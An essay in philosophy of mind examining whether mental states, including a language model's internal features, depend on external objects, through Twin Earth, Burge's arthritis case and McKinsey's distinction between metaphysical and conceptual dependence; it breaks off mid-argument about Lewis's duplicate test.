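# Do an AI system's internal states depend on the things they are about?

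## What does it mean for a system's internal states to depend on outside objects?

A representational state is a state that is about something, such as a belief that dolphins are mammals or a hope of finding water. Externalism, or anti-individualism, is the view in the philosophy of mind that many representational states are the kinds of state they are partly because of relations to things outside the system that has them. Internalists hold that the thinker's own make-up alone settles what kind of state it is. The dispute took its present form in the 1970s, when it concerned human beings. Philosophers have since extended it to artificial systems, especially language models, because they produce fluent sentences about water and cities even though some of them are connected to those things only through text.

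To individuate a state is to say what makes it the kind of state it is, and therefore when two states are of the same kind. The referent of a word or a state is the object, kind or property that it is about. Its content is what it represents, and its vehicle is the physical or numerical pattern that carries the content, much as ink carries a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* distinguishes externalism about content from the extended mind thesis, which says that the vehicles themselves sometimes extend beyond the body. A content externalist doesn't have to accept the extended mind thesis, because the pattern can be entirely inside a skull or a computer while something outside helps make it the kind of state it is.

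In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the labels "wide" for states that depend on things outside the system and "narrow" for states that do not. Jealousy, in the ordinary sense of the word, is wide because nobody can be jealous of a person who does not exist. Putnam thought that philosophers since Descartes had tried to use only narrow states, which would require them to redefine jealousy so that a man could be jealous of his own hallucinations. "Depends" can mean several things, and philosophers disagree about which meaning externalism needs.

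### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet nearly identical to ours. Its English speakers use the word "water" for a liquid that fills their rivers, looks and tastes like water, and quenches thirst, but has a long, complicated chemical formula that he abbreviates to XYZ. He sets the example in 1750, before either planet had chemistry. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth are duplicates in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. On Putnam's account, Oscar₁'s word "water" still applies to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, although scientists would have needed about fifty more years to discover what the two liquids were made of. A speaker's psychological state therefore does not by itself determine what his words are true of.

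Putnam argues that the word "water" picked out H₂O even when nobody had heard of H₂O, because a speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff his community mostly calls "water". Later investigation can discover what makes it the same liquid. Putnam also gives a more ordinary example that doesn't involve a second planet. He could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, just as they do when anyone else uses them.

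In *Individualism and the mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) varied the community while keeping the natural world the same. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, most of them true, such as that he has had it for years and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines a second situation in which the patient has the same body, history and sensations, and hears and utters the same word forms at the same times, but doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various ailments outside the joints. The patient could not have picked up the notion of arthritis in that community, so when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh" he expresses a different belief, which may well be true. Burge concludes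 that the contents of the man's thoughts differ between the two situations, even though everything inside him, described without mention of what it is about, is the same.

Neither case has persuaded everyone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Eddy Zemach objected that pointing at a glass in 1750 could not have singled out H₂O, and that Putnam simply stipulates that it did. Tim Crane argued that Burge's patient has the same dispositions in both situations and therefore the same concept. That concept is broader than arthritis, and his neighbours share it in only one of the situations. Michael McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, denied that the example shows that all ascriptions of content depend on social facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*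 reports a 2009 poll in which 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism, a thin majority for a position that had passed as orthodoxy for decades, and 20% went the other way. The same doubts apply to machine versions of these cases.

### Cause, referent and kind

Three claims are often conflated in this literature: that outside things cause an inner state, that they determine what it refers to, and that they make it the kind of state it is.

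Internalists accept that outside objects can cause internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of radiation, which can cause cancer even though having cancer is an internal physical condition. A mosquito bite depends on its cause in a stronger sense, because a mark counts as a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it. If a surgeon made a mark that no examination of the skin could distinguish from a real bite, it still wouldn't be one. Sunburn depends on the sun in the same way, yet it is located on the skin, which corrects the common misunderstanding that a state must itself be outside if something outside makes it the kind of state it is.

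An outside object can also determine which thing a state is about without changing what kind of state it is. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, describes Alfred, who believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If someone swaps the apple, without Alfred noticing, for one that looks the same but is rotten inside, his belief goes from true to false. Burge sees no reason to say that Alfred is now in a different state of mind, because Alfred is applying the same content to a different object.

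The claim about kinds is stronger, and Burge calls it anti-individualism. In a later interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that the natures of most representational states depend "constitutively" on relations to a wider environment, which he explains as "depending for what it is to be a given mental state". These relations include causal links in the individual's learning or in the evolution of the species, and links through other people, on whom a speaker relies for contact with the thing he talks about.

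In Putnam's account of Twin Earth, the Oscars have the same thoughts and differ only in what their words apply to. He compared "water" to words like "here" and "now", which keep their meaning but apply to different places and times depending on the speaker. If that were right, the Oscars' case would be like that of Alfred and his two apples. Burge argues in *Other Bodies* that it is wrong. Suppose "water" meant something like "the same liquid as the stuff around here". An English speaker who landed on Twin Earth and called the stuff in a stream "water" would then be speaking the truth, because "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. But by Putnam's own account, the speaker would be mistaken. So "water" does not shift as "here" does, and the difference between the planets must lie in what the words mean and in the thoughts people express with them.

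Burge gives two more reasons for this. The man on Twin Earth has never encountered water, anyone who has, or any word for it, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept of water. And if he did have the concept, a large share of his everyday beliefs, such as "that is water", would be false while his twin's were true, even though both men formed their beliefs in parallel and equally successful ways.

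These are good arguments against treating "water" as a hidden indexical, like "here". They are less decisive against someone who, like Jerry Fodor, grants that the twins differ in one kind of content but insists that they share another. Fodor held that the twins share narrow content, which he understood as a function from contexts to wide contents. The function yields a thought about H₂O on Earth and one about XYZ on Twin Earth. On this view, two thinkers can be in the same kind of state when states are classified by narrow content, and in different kinds when they are classified by wide content.

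### What is inside a language model

In an AI system, an internal state is a pattern in the weights or activations that does work in producing the outputs. The weights, or parameters, are numbers that training adjusts and that then normally stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each input. Most current language models are transformers, a design that turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of *d* numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the list: an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the state after layer ℓ, for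 an input *x*, as

h_ℓ(x) = h_0(x) + Σ_{k=1…ℓ} [ Attn_k(h_{k−1}(x)) + MLP_k(h′_k(x)) ],

where h_0 is the initial list for each token and h′_k is the state once layer *k*'s attention module has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The *h*'s are activations. The weights sit inside the functions Attn and MLP, and in the table that supplies h_0.

Researchers first hoped to identify what individual neurons stood for, but many neurons responded to several things with no evident connection, so researchers turned to features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. In the simplest case, the structure is a direction, a fixed list of numbers φ, and the product φᵀh(x) measures how strongly the feature is present in an input x. A researcher who claims to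 have found a feature for the colour blue should be able to show that the product is high where the text concerns blue things, and that pushing the activations along φ shifts the output towards blue. The idea that concepts are directions has well-documented exceptions, and the survey treats it as a useful approximation.

The claim that a direction tracks something is weaker than the claim that it represents it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating language models as human, cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark that found directions for place and time in the Llama-2 models. It cautions that a mapping between inner states and outer facts does not establish representation, because models of different design can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of their input. Knowing what a feature tracks therefore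 does not settle what its content is.

### The paired models

David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, applied the Twin Earth thought experiment to a case close to that of a machine. He imagined two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, that have no senses and interact with the world only through language. Both process and produce the word "water", but the one on Earth refers to H₂O and the one on Twin Earth to XYZ, because each got the word through a community in contact with the liquid. Chalmers is more cautious about language models. If they refer to anything, he sees nothing that would prevent their surroundings from determining what they refer to, as with the two thinkers.

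Add a training run to Chalmers's case and the result is a pair of models whose every number is open to inspection. Engineers on Earth train a network on an archive of texts that people wrote before anyone knew any chemistry. Engineers on Twin Earth do the same with an archive from their own planet. (Nobody in 1750 could have built the computers, so the engineers live much later, but they use only the old texts.) The two archives match string for string. The engineers also use the same code, the same order of texts and the same random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights. Training then proceeds in small steps. In the plainest version each step is

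θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t ; B_t),

where θ_t stands for the weights after *t* steps, B_t for the batch of text in use, L for the model's error in predicting that text, and η for the size of the step. If θ_0 is the same on both planets and so is B_0, then θ_1 is the same, and so on to the last step. Real hardware sometimes adds numbers in a varying order and introduces small rounding differences, so the arithmetic has to run in the same order too. With that proviso the final weights are identical, and so are the activations for any given prompt. No check on the files would tell one archive from the other, or one model from the other.

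The date of the archives matters because later texts would contain chemistry, and "H₂O" and "XYZ" are different strings. The arthritis case is harder to adapt for the same reason. Burge can suppose that his patient never heard anything that contradicted his use of the word, but a large collection of medical writing would contain the definition, which differs between the two communities.

Zemach's worry about 1750 also applies to the models. Burge set the early date aside as harder to interpret, and instead imagined two planets where chemistry is known and only his two thinkers are ignorant of it. To do the same for the models, we could start from modern archives and delete every passage that bears on what the liquid is made of. The remaining texts would match, even though the communities that wrote them know what the liquid is. Models are a cleaner case than people in one respect, because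 a list of weights contains no liquid. Human bodies are mostly water, so no one on Twin Earth could be an exact physical duplicate of anyone here, and Burge had to suggest using aluminium instead.

Suppose researchers on Earth find a direction in their model that responds to passages about rivers, rain and thirst, and strengthening it pushes the output towards those topics. They label it "water". Their colleagues on Twin Earth find the same direction, get the same test results and choose the same label, but if Putnam is right, they mean something different by it. The models' causal histories differ, since H₂O filled the rivers that Earth's writers described and XYZ filled the rivers that Twin Earth's writers described. If the models refer to anything, Chalmers's reasoning suggests that they refer to different things.

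It is harder to say whether the states differ in kind. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), hold that two believers with the same computational organisation can have different beliefs because of the liquid around them, and they recommend an externalist approach to the content of AI systems too. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that if externalism is correct, an interpreter will probably have to know an AI system's environment as well as its computations. But he also thinks that all mental states have narrow content as well as wide content, which would give the paired models something in common beyond their numbers. He also asks whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. If the direction labelled "water" were only about the word, including its spelling and the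 words it appears with, the chemistry of the rivers would make no difference to it. The two models may therefore contain the same kind of state, or two kinds of state with the same vehicle, and we can't tell which from the files.

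## What are the metaphysical and conceptual readings, and why is one called trivial?

Externalists usually state their view in terms of dependence. They hold that Oscar's thought that water is wet depends on water, or at least on people who have come across water. Burge relied on a notion of necessary dependence throughout a 1988 paper on self-knowledge without explaining it, and McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, distinguished two things it could mean. He argued that the metaphysical reading makes externalism so weak that most of its opponents would accept it. He argued that the conceptual reading makes it controversial, but requires externalists to give up the idea that people can know what they are thinking just by reflecting.

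McKinsey limits the argument to what he calls neutral states, such as thinking, believing and wanting, whose contents can be false. This excludes states like knowledge, which depend on the facts by definition, since nobody can know something false. He also describes the states as people report them, with a that-clause, as in "Oscar is thinking that water is wet".

### Two meanings of "depends"

A proposition p metaphysically entails a proposition q when it is impossible for p to be true and q false. In symbols this is □(p → q), where the box means "necessarily". The entailment holds whether or not anyone could work it out. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that people can discover some necessary truths, such as that water is H₂O, only by observation. If he is right, "there is water in this glass" metaphysically entails "there is H₂O in this glass", and did so even in 1750, when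 nobody could have inferred the second from the first by reasoning alone.

On McKinsey's definition, p conceptually implies q when a person could correctly deduce q from p, using a self-evident rule of logic at each step and adding only necessary or conceptual truths knowable without observation as premises. For example, anyone who knows what "sister" means can deduce from "Anna's sister is a doctor" that Anna has a sibling. The sentence about the glass does not conceptually imply anything about H₂O, because we know the composition of water only through observation and so cannot use it as a premise. As McKinsey points out in *Externalism and Privileged Access are Inconsistent*, every conceptual implication is also a metaphysical entailment but not the other way round, so an externalist who claims conceptual implication is making a stronger claim than one who claims only metaphysical entailment.

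McKinsey thought Burge had the weaker, metaphysical relation in mind, because Burge drew an analogy with Descartes. Descartes found that he could be certain of himself and his thoughts while doubting that any bodies existed, and he inferred that he could exist without a body. Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes's inability to deduce the existence of bodies may reveal something about his concepts, but he and his thoughts could still be entirely physical. Burge accused his critics of repeating Descartes's mistake. McKinsey replied that the comparison works only if the dependence in question is metaphysical, since that is the kind a thinker can fail to detect however well he reasons.

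### Oscar's mother

Kripke also argued that a person could not have had different biological parents. Someone born to another couple might have looked like Oscar and had his name, but would have been someone else. McKinsey treats this as plausible and builds on it. If Oscar could not have existed without his mother, then "Oscar exists" metaphysically entails "Oscar's mother exists". Oscar has to exist to think anything or to weigh seventy kilos, so his having any property at all entails that his mother, an object outside him, exists. If a state is wide whenever it metaphysically entails the existence of an outside object, then every state Oscar is in is wide.

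McKinsey (1994), in *Accepting the Consequences of Anti-Individualism*, adds that we could say the same of the egg and sperm from which Oscar developed, or of DNA. He also gives the example of Oscar's thought that 2 + 2 = 4, which is about as narrow as a thought can be but entails the existence of Oscar's mother just as his thought about water does. So if the thought about water is wide in this sense, the thought about arithmetic is too. Nothing would count as narrow, and externalism would follow from token materialism, the common view that each particular mental event is a physical event.

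"Trivial" here means that every state passes the test for being wide, so the test doesn't distinguish some states from others. Kripke's claim about parents isn't itself trivial, and someone could reject it. But McKinsey argues that an internalist has no reason to, because accepting that people need parents doesn't weaken internalism.

So far, though, the argument shows only that Oscar's thinking that water is wet entails that his mother exists. Other thinkers can be in the same kind of state, and nothing yet rules out one who never had a mother. McKinsey replied in 1994 that a materialist should find it very implausible that any being could be in any psychological state if there were no other physical objects.

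### A thinker alone in the universe

McKinsey (2002), in *Forms of Externalism and Privileged Access*, described his original wording as "rather infelicitously expressed" and rebuilt the argument so that it covers every possible thinker. He gives the metaphysical externalist a definition. A psychological property S is wide if and only if, necessarily, any person's having S metaphysically entails that some contingent object exists other than that person, the person's parts, and the person's mental states, acts and experiences. A contingent object is one that might not have existed, so numbers don't count, if numbers exist necessarily. Write Sx for "x has S", and Oyx for "y is a contingent object other than x, x's parts and x's mental states, acts and experiences". The definition then comes to

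S is wide if and only if □∀x (Sx → ∃y Oyx).

A narrow property is one that is not wide, so it has to meet the opposite condition:

◇∃x (Sx ∧ ¬∃y Oyx).

The diamond means "possibly", so the formula means that there could be someone who had S while nothing contingent existed except that person and their own parts and mental states. A narrow property would be one that a thinker could have while alone in the universe.

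McKinsey doubts that any property meets this condition. No property of a human being could, because no human being could have existed without their parents. Perhaps only beings of a certain complexity can think, and perhaps anything that complex by its nature depends on other things. In that case, even the thought that one is a thinking thing, Descartes's example of something he could be sure of whatever the world was like, would count as wide. McKinsey concludes that an externalist who adopts the definition has won by "defining his opponents out of existence".

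This version is more careful than the earlier one, and its conclusion is weaker. McKinsey no longer says that every psychological property probably is wide in the metaphysical sense, only that for all anyone knows every cognitive property might be. He is right to weaken the claim that much. Materialism alone implies that thinkers are made of matter, but not that a thinker needs matter beyond its own parts. Suppose that a brain came together by chance in an otherwise empty universe and briefly wondered whether God exists. If that is possible, wondering whether God exists is narrow by this definition. Descartes thought that he could exist as a mind in a universe with no bodies, so he would have said that many properties are narrow, and for him the metaphysical reading would not have been trivial. McKinsey's complaint holds whether or not a solitary thinker is possible. Internalists and externalists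 were not arguing about that, so a definition that makes their dispute depend on it misses what they disagreed about.

### Dave and the janitor

McKinsey notes that Putnam first explained the labels "wide" and "narrow" in terms of logical possibility. McKinsey instead proposes that a state is wide when its description conceptually implies that outside objects exist. His reason, given in *The Semantic Basis of Externalism* (2001), is that states are wide because of the meanings of the words we use to ascribe them.

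Dave, a new graduate student who has not yet met the department chair, Larry, sees him cleaning the seminar room in old clothes and remarks that the janitor is hardworking. Someone who overhears tells a colleague, "Dave thinks that Larry is a janitor." In McKinsey's view, the speaker uses "Larry" simply to pick Larry out. The speaker isn't describing how Dave thinks of him, since Dave doesn't know his name or that he is the chair. On this view, the speaker asserts that Dave bears a certain relation to Larry, that of having a thought about him to the effect that he is a janitor. It is a truth of logic that if one thing bears a relation to another, the other exists. So we can deduce from "Dave thinks that Larry is a janitor" that Larry exists.

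We can't deduce in the same way that Dave's mother exists. If Kripke is right, she had to exist for Dave to think anything, but this doesn't follow from the meaning of "Dave", "thinks" or "janitor". We also can't deduce from "Dave thinks that 2 + 2 = 4" that any contingent object outside Dave exists. McKinsey's criterion therefore counts the thought about Larry as wide and the thought about arithmetic as narrow, as everyone in the dispute would want, and it needs no special clause to exclude Dave's mother.

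The criterion needs one adjustment, which McKinsey makes in a note to the 2002 paper. If a property were wide only when *everyone* who had it needed something external, thinking of Larry that he is a professor would be narrow, because Larry could think this of himself without needing anything external. McKinsey therefore also counts a property as wide when it always requires a particular object and at least one possible owner of the property is distinct from that object.

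Whether a description of someone's thought is wide in this sense depends on the words it uses. McKinsey holds that most ordinary names have no descriptive meaning and serve only to refer. He allows exceptions such as "Homer", "King Arthur" and "God", where everyone relies on the same few descriptions because nobody can point to the bearer of the name. "Jones thinks that God is omniscient" can be true whether or not there is a God, so it ascribes a narrow property. He concedes that wideness is harder to establish for words like "water". On his account, the meaning of "water" is roughly the rule that a thing is water if it belongs to the same natural kind as the watery stuff found in our environment. "Our" refers to the human inhabitants of Earth, so the rule could exist without water but not without them.

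This resembles the hidden-indexical view that Burge rejected, but McKinsey seems able to avoid Burge's objection. The "our" in McKinsey's rule is part of the statement of what the English word means, and it still refers to the people of Earth even when an English speaker is on Twin Earth.

Burge's arthritis patient fits the conceptual reading less well. McKinsey observes that the patient needs other speakers only because he doesn't fully understand what arthritis is. Having the thought while understanding it badly therefore requires a community, but for all the example shows, someone who fully grasped the concept could think that arthritis is painful without depending on anyone. If so, the thought itself isn't wide on either reading, and an externalist who accepts McKinsey's terms loses one of the two examples that made externalism persuasive.

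McKinsey also argues that a concept cannot depend on outside things metaphysically without depending on them conceptually. He suggests that people are tempted to think it can because it is metaphysically but not conceptually necessary that water is H₂O, but that is a fact about water, not about the concept of water. An externalist could conclude that the concept of water requires H₂O by holding that it conceptually requires water and adding the chemical discovery that water is H₂O, but this route begins with a conceptual connection. Without one, McKinsey says, the externalist must suppose that concepts have hidden natures which scientists could uncover as they uncovered the nature of gold. He finds this unintelligible because concepts are abstract, like numbers. The argument has some force against hidden natures in concepts, but less against hidden natures in a particular thinker's states,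 which are not abstract and might well have natures that nobody could infer from their descriptions.

McKinsey distinguishes the description of a thought from its nature. For him, a property individuates a thought when a person in any possible situation would have that same thought if and only if he had a thought with that property. McKinsey accepts that many descriptions of thoughts are wide but denies that the wide properties they ascribe ever individuate the thoughts. One of his reasons is that two thoughts can concern the same object, attribute the same thing to it, and still differ. Suppose that Dave later hears the department's chair give a long report, fails to recognise him as the man from the seminar room, and thinks that he too is hardworking. Dave has now thought the same thing of the same man twice, but he could give up one of these opinions and keep the other. If McKinsey is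 right about this, an externalist could be right about how thoughts are described and still not have shown that outside objects make a thought the kind of thought it is.

### Brueckner's objection

Anthony Brueckner's 1992 reply to McKinsey dealt partly with the conceptual reading. McKinsey had used "E" for the outside fact that Oscar's thought about water was supposed to imply, but never said what E was. MIT's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, a handout for a philosophy course, goes through the candidates that Brueckner tried. Oscar's thought does not conceptually imply that there is H₂O around him, because the deduction would need chemistry. An externalist can also deny that the thought implies that water exists. Suppose that in a world with hydrogen and oxygen but no compound of the two, scientists theorise about such a compound, call it "swater" and discuss it on television. If Oscar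 picked up the word and wondered whether swater is wet, he would arguably be wondering whether water is wet, although there isn't any. Burge held much the same view. Gerken's *A False Dilemma for Anti-Individualism* (2007) quotes him as saying that a person could have beliefs involving the concept of water even if no water existed.

Brueckner's last candidate was that some physical thing other than Oscar exists, and he asked whether we can be sure that Oscar couldn't know this by reflection. The handout adds a candidate that Brueckner seems to have overlooked, namely that either water exists or someone in Oscar's community theorises that it does. This is arguably a conceptual implication, and Oscar could apparently learn it only by observation.

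McKinsey answered in 2002 that he had left E open on purpose, because his argument was meant to work against any version of externalism. That is a fair defense of the argument's structure, but the conceptual reading is useful only if some thoughts do imply an outside fact. The search for E suggests that the case for this is much stronger for names like "Larry" than for "water", the debate's original example.

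According to McKinsey, Brueckner mainly objected that the argument rested on a misunderstanding, because Burge's necessary dependence is much weaker than conceptual implication and is apparently just metaphysical dependence. McKinsey replied that he had already attributed that view to Burge and argued that it made externalism trivial. He thought Brueckner had chosen one side of the dilemma without answering the argument against it. Brueckner returned to the dispute in *The Characteristic Thesis of Anti-Individualism* (1995) and *Externalism and privileged access are consistent* (2007), which appeared in the same volume as McKinsey's case for the opposite conclusion.

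In the 1994 paper, McKinsey also considered an objection that Brueckner's remarks suggested to him. According to this objection, externalists claim that Oscar's thought about water requires something outside Oscar that is connected with its being a thought about *water*, not merely that it requires something outside him. His mother's existence is irrelevant to that claim because she has no such connection to the thought.

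McKinsey called this objection irrelevant. He had called trivial only the general thesis that many thoughts metaphysically depend on the existence of external objects, not every particular claim about content. He could not see why anyone should care whether the thought that water is wet depends on H₂O unless the answer supported some general conclusion. He said the particular claim matters because it seems to count against a view common since Descartes, that the contents of our thoughts are independent of any contingent facts about the external world.

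The first half of this answer succeeds. "Many thoughts metaphysically entail that outside objects exist" is a useless statement of externalism. The second half is much less convincing, because an externalist can instead claim that many thoughts depend on outside things *because of what they are thoughts about*. That claim is as general as McKinsey could ask, and it contradicts the Cartesian view he mentions, which was itself a view about contents. Oscar's need for a mother doesn't make the claim trivial either. Both Oscars have mothers, so having a mother can't explain any difference between what they think, whereas the difference between the two liquids might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrowness along these lines, saying that a content is narrow if it could not have been different unless the thinker had been different in some intrinsic respect.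 By that definition, the thought that 2 + 2 = 4 can be narrow even if Oscar could not have existed without his ancestors.

McKinsey anticipated part of this in his 1991 paper, where he considered an externalist who says that metaphysical entailment is necessary but not sufficient for a state to be wide. He replied that Burge could not say this, because Burge was trying to show that wide thoughts are compatible with self-knowledge by showing that thoughts with metaphysical entailments are. If wideness requires something more than entailment, that extra requirement could still conflict with self-knowledge. The reasoning is correct, but it only shows that such an externalist would need a new defence of self-knowledge. It doesn't show that the stronger notion of wideness is trivial, or that it has to be conceptual implication.

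The stronger notion is harder to state exactly. According to McKinsey, several philosophers, including Bruce Russell and Tom Stoneham, suggested to him counting only the entailments for which the property itself is responsible, and ignoring those that follow from the thinker's existence. McKinsey agrees that this would stop the definition from counting every property as wide, but says he can't find a way to define it in metaphysical terms. The obvious attempt is to require that the thinker's existence alone does not entail that other things exist. But then a property can be wide only if those who have it could have existed alone in the universe. If no thinker could have, no property is wide under this definition.

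That attempt fails partly because it asks only whether *something* exists outside the thinker. We could instead name the thing and say that a thought depends on it when having that thought entails that the thing exists and having other thoughts does not. Dave's thought about the janitor then depends on Larry, and none of his thoughts depends on his mother, because they all entail her existence. McKinsey says that his own more complex attempts ran into similar problems, though he doesn't set them out, and this one has a problem too. Suppose that Larry has a daughter who thinks that he is a janitor. If Kripke is right about parents, every thought she has entails that Larry exists, so by this test her thought about him depends on him no more than her thoughts about arithmetic do. Larry must exist for her to have that thought, both because he is her father and because the thought is about him,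 but only the second reason concerns its content. The test can't distinguish these reasons because it considers only whether a thought entails that Larry exists, and not why it does.

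## Is there a reading that is neither trivial nor purely conceptual?

Without Larry, his daughter could not think that he is a janitor or that 2 + 2 = 4. An externalist who wants to treat these cases differently has to explain why each thought depends on him. Burge tries to do this with his notion of constitutive dependence.

### What makes a thought the thought it is

Burge holds that relations to the environment are part of the nature of most representational states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains a state's nature as what it must have to be the state it is. Content is part of that nature, so a belief with a different content would be a different belief.

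Oscar's thought that water is wet depends on his mother only because Oscar himself does. She plays no part in what it is to think that water is wet. His neighbour, who has different parents, could think the same thing even if Oscar's mother had never lived. McKinsey concedes this in his 1991 paper, writing that it would "not be for this kind of reason" that Oscar's state is wide. McKinsey locates wideness in the meaning of the description, whereas Burge locates it in the nature of the state.

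The same reasoning helps with Larry's daughter. A student unrelated to Larry also needs him in order to think that he is a janitor, but not in order to do arithmetic. So the daughter's thought about Larry requires him for a reason that applies to anyone who has that thought, while her arithmetic requires him only because he is her parent. Comparing thinkers in this way doesn't define constitutive dependence, though. If every possible thinker needed some matter outside itself, the comparison would show that arithmetic needs outside matter, but that matter wouldn't be what makes a thought about 2 + 2 the thought it is. Burge's notion therefore draws finer distinctions than any claim about what must exist if a thought does. But he explains it by paraphrase, so a critic who doubts that thoughts have natures has no independent test for it.

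The closest thing to a test is a pattern that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies in several of Burge's arguments, including the one about arthritis. We keep a person's individual make-up fixed, change his surroundings so that his mistaken beliefs are true, and ask whether he could still think about the original kind of thing if he had no other way of acquiring the concept. If he couldn't, Burge holds that the person's relations to his surroundings explain the difference in what he can think about.

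A state can depend constitutively on something that isn't physical. In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge says that for beliefs in logic and mathematics the dominant relation is successful representation of the subject matter. The thought that 2 + 2 = 4 can therefore depend on something beyond the thinker without depending on rivers or other people.

Burge also finds this kind of dependence in the science of vision, where nobody could discover it by reflecting on the meanings of words. Mohan Matthen, who reviewed Burge's collected essays on the mind for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his use of David Marr's theory of how the brain processes images. Some states of the visual system respond to "zero-crossings" in the image on the retina, which mark abrupt changes in brightness. The theory treats those states as representing edges, meaning sudden changes in the depth, orientation,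 reflectance or lighting of surfaces in the world. Without that assumption, it couldn't explain how the system can misrepresent the world. In a different environment, a state that registered a zero-crossing would not have represented an edge. Matthen finds this more persuasive than appeals to intuition, but adds that someone still needs to extend the argument explicitly to beliefs and other states that involve language. The argument would probably need the same extension to cover the states of a language model.

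Burge's reading partly overlaps with the conceptual one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we can know without observation that empirical representations of the environment depend partly on causal relations with that environment. If he is right, we can deduce from "Oscar has such a representation" that Oscar stands in causal relations to something around him, which is a conceptual implication in McKinsey's sense. But it takes empirical work to find out which things a given state depends on, just as it took chemistry to discover that water is H₂O. Connecting a brain state with edges, for example, requires a theory of vision.

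### Comparing duplicates

Jaegwon Kim (1982), in *Psychophysical Supervenience*, imagines an atom-for-atom replica of himself. Kim is thinking of Vienna and picturing an old church he was fond of there. The replica, in the same brain state, has the same image and the same tendency to utter sentences containing the word "Vienna". Kim denies that it is thinking of Vienna, because it lacks his historical connection with the city. He thinks the replica would also not share his desire to eat a particular hamburger, though it would share his desire to eat some hamburger or other.

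Kim wanted to defend the view that a person's present physical make-up determines his psychological states, so he needed a way to set aside states like thinking of Vienna. He proposed that a property is internal if a thing could have it even if no contingent object wholly distinct from that thing existed. The thing's own parts don't count as wholly distinct from it. He also required that having the property not depend on the thing existing at other times, which excludes remembering. Apart from that requirement, McKinsey's later condition for a narrow property is almost the same.

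David Lewis's *Extrinsic Properties* (1983) gives a counterexample to Kim's definition. Call a thing lonely if it coexists with no contingent object wholly distinct from it. A thing can be lonely when no such object exists, so Kim's definition counts loneliness as internal. But a pebble in an otherwise empty universe could have a perfect duplicate on a crowded beach, and the duplicate wouldn't be lonely. Lewis also mentions the property of either being lonely or coexisting with exactly six pigs. It too depends on a thing's surroundings, although a thing can have it when nothing else exists.

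McKinsey's metaphysical definition has the same gap as Kim's. Under it, the property of thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 while alone in the universe would count as narrow, even though a duplicate of the thinker could lack that property just by not being alone.

Lewis's own mark of an intrinsic property is that perfect duplicates always share it. We can turn this into a definition of wideness: a state is wide if two systems alike in every intrinsic respect can differ in whether they have it. Written out, S is wide if and only if

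∃w ∃w′ ∃x ∃y [ Dup(x,w; y,w′) ∧ S(x,w) ∧ ¬S(y,w′) ],

where w and w′ are possible worlds and Dup(x,w; y,w′) means that x, as it is in w, is a perfect duplicate of y, as it is in w′. The formula allows for two worlds because a lonely thing has no duplicate beside it in its own. By this definition loneliness is wide, even though it entails no outside object.

The definition assumes that we already know what "intrinsic" means. Lewis pointed out that perfect duplicates are things with the same intrinsic properties, so the test can't explain what an intrinsic property is. He thought it would be acceptable, though disappointing, to take one of these notions as basic. That may be good enough for Twin Earth, but an AI system's intrinsic properties are harder to list.

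The duplicate test and the entailment test can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose, as McKinsey thinks possible, that nothing complex enough to think could exist alone. Believing that 2 + 2 = 4 would then entail that objects outside the believer exist. But every duplicate of the believer would also exist alongside other objects, and the supposition gives no reason to think that one duplicate would have the belief while another lacked it. The belief would therefore be wide by the entailment test and narrow by the duplicate test.

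This result depends on why thinkers can't exist alone. Perhaps a solitary thing could have exactly Oscar's make-up but wouldn't count as thinking, because thinking requires a community. Oscar would then believe that 2 + 2 = 4 and his solitary duplicate wouldn't, and the belief would be wide by both tests. Lewis would have to say this if he accepted that thinkers can't exist alone, because he holds that everything has a solitary duplicate in some possible world.

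The example of Oscar's mother doesn't raise this problem. Kripke claims that Oscar himself couldn't have existed without her. Something exactly like Oscar might still have formed by chance, without a mother, and done the same sums.

### McKinsey's objections to the duplicate test

McKinsey discusses this definition under the name "S-wide" and rejects it. When Descartes thinks that he himself is a thinking thing, McKinsey says, he has the property of thinking in the first person, about Descartes, that he is a thinking thing. Only Descartes could have that property, so his duplicate lacks it, and the definition counts the thought as wide when it ought to be a model of narrowness. But this happens only because McKinsey includes Descartes in the property. The duplicate also thinks himself to be a thinking thing, and McKinsey uses that same description in his 2002 paper when he lists paradigms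 of narrowness.

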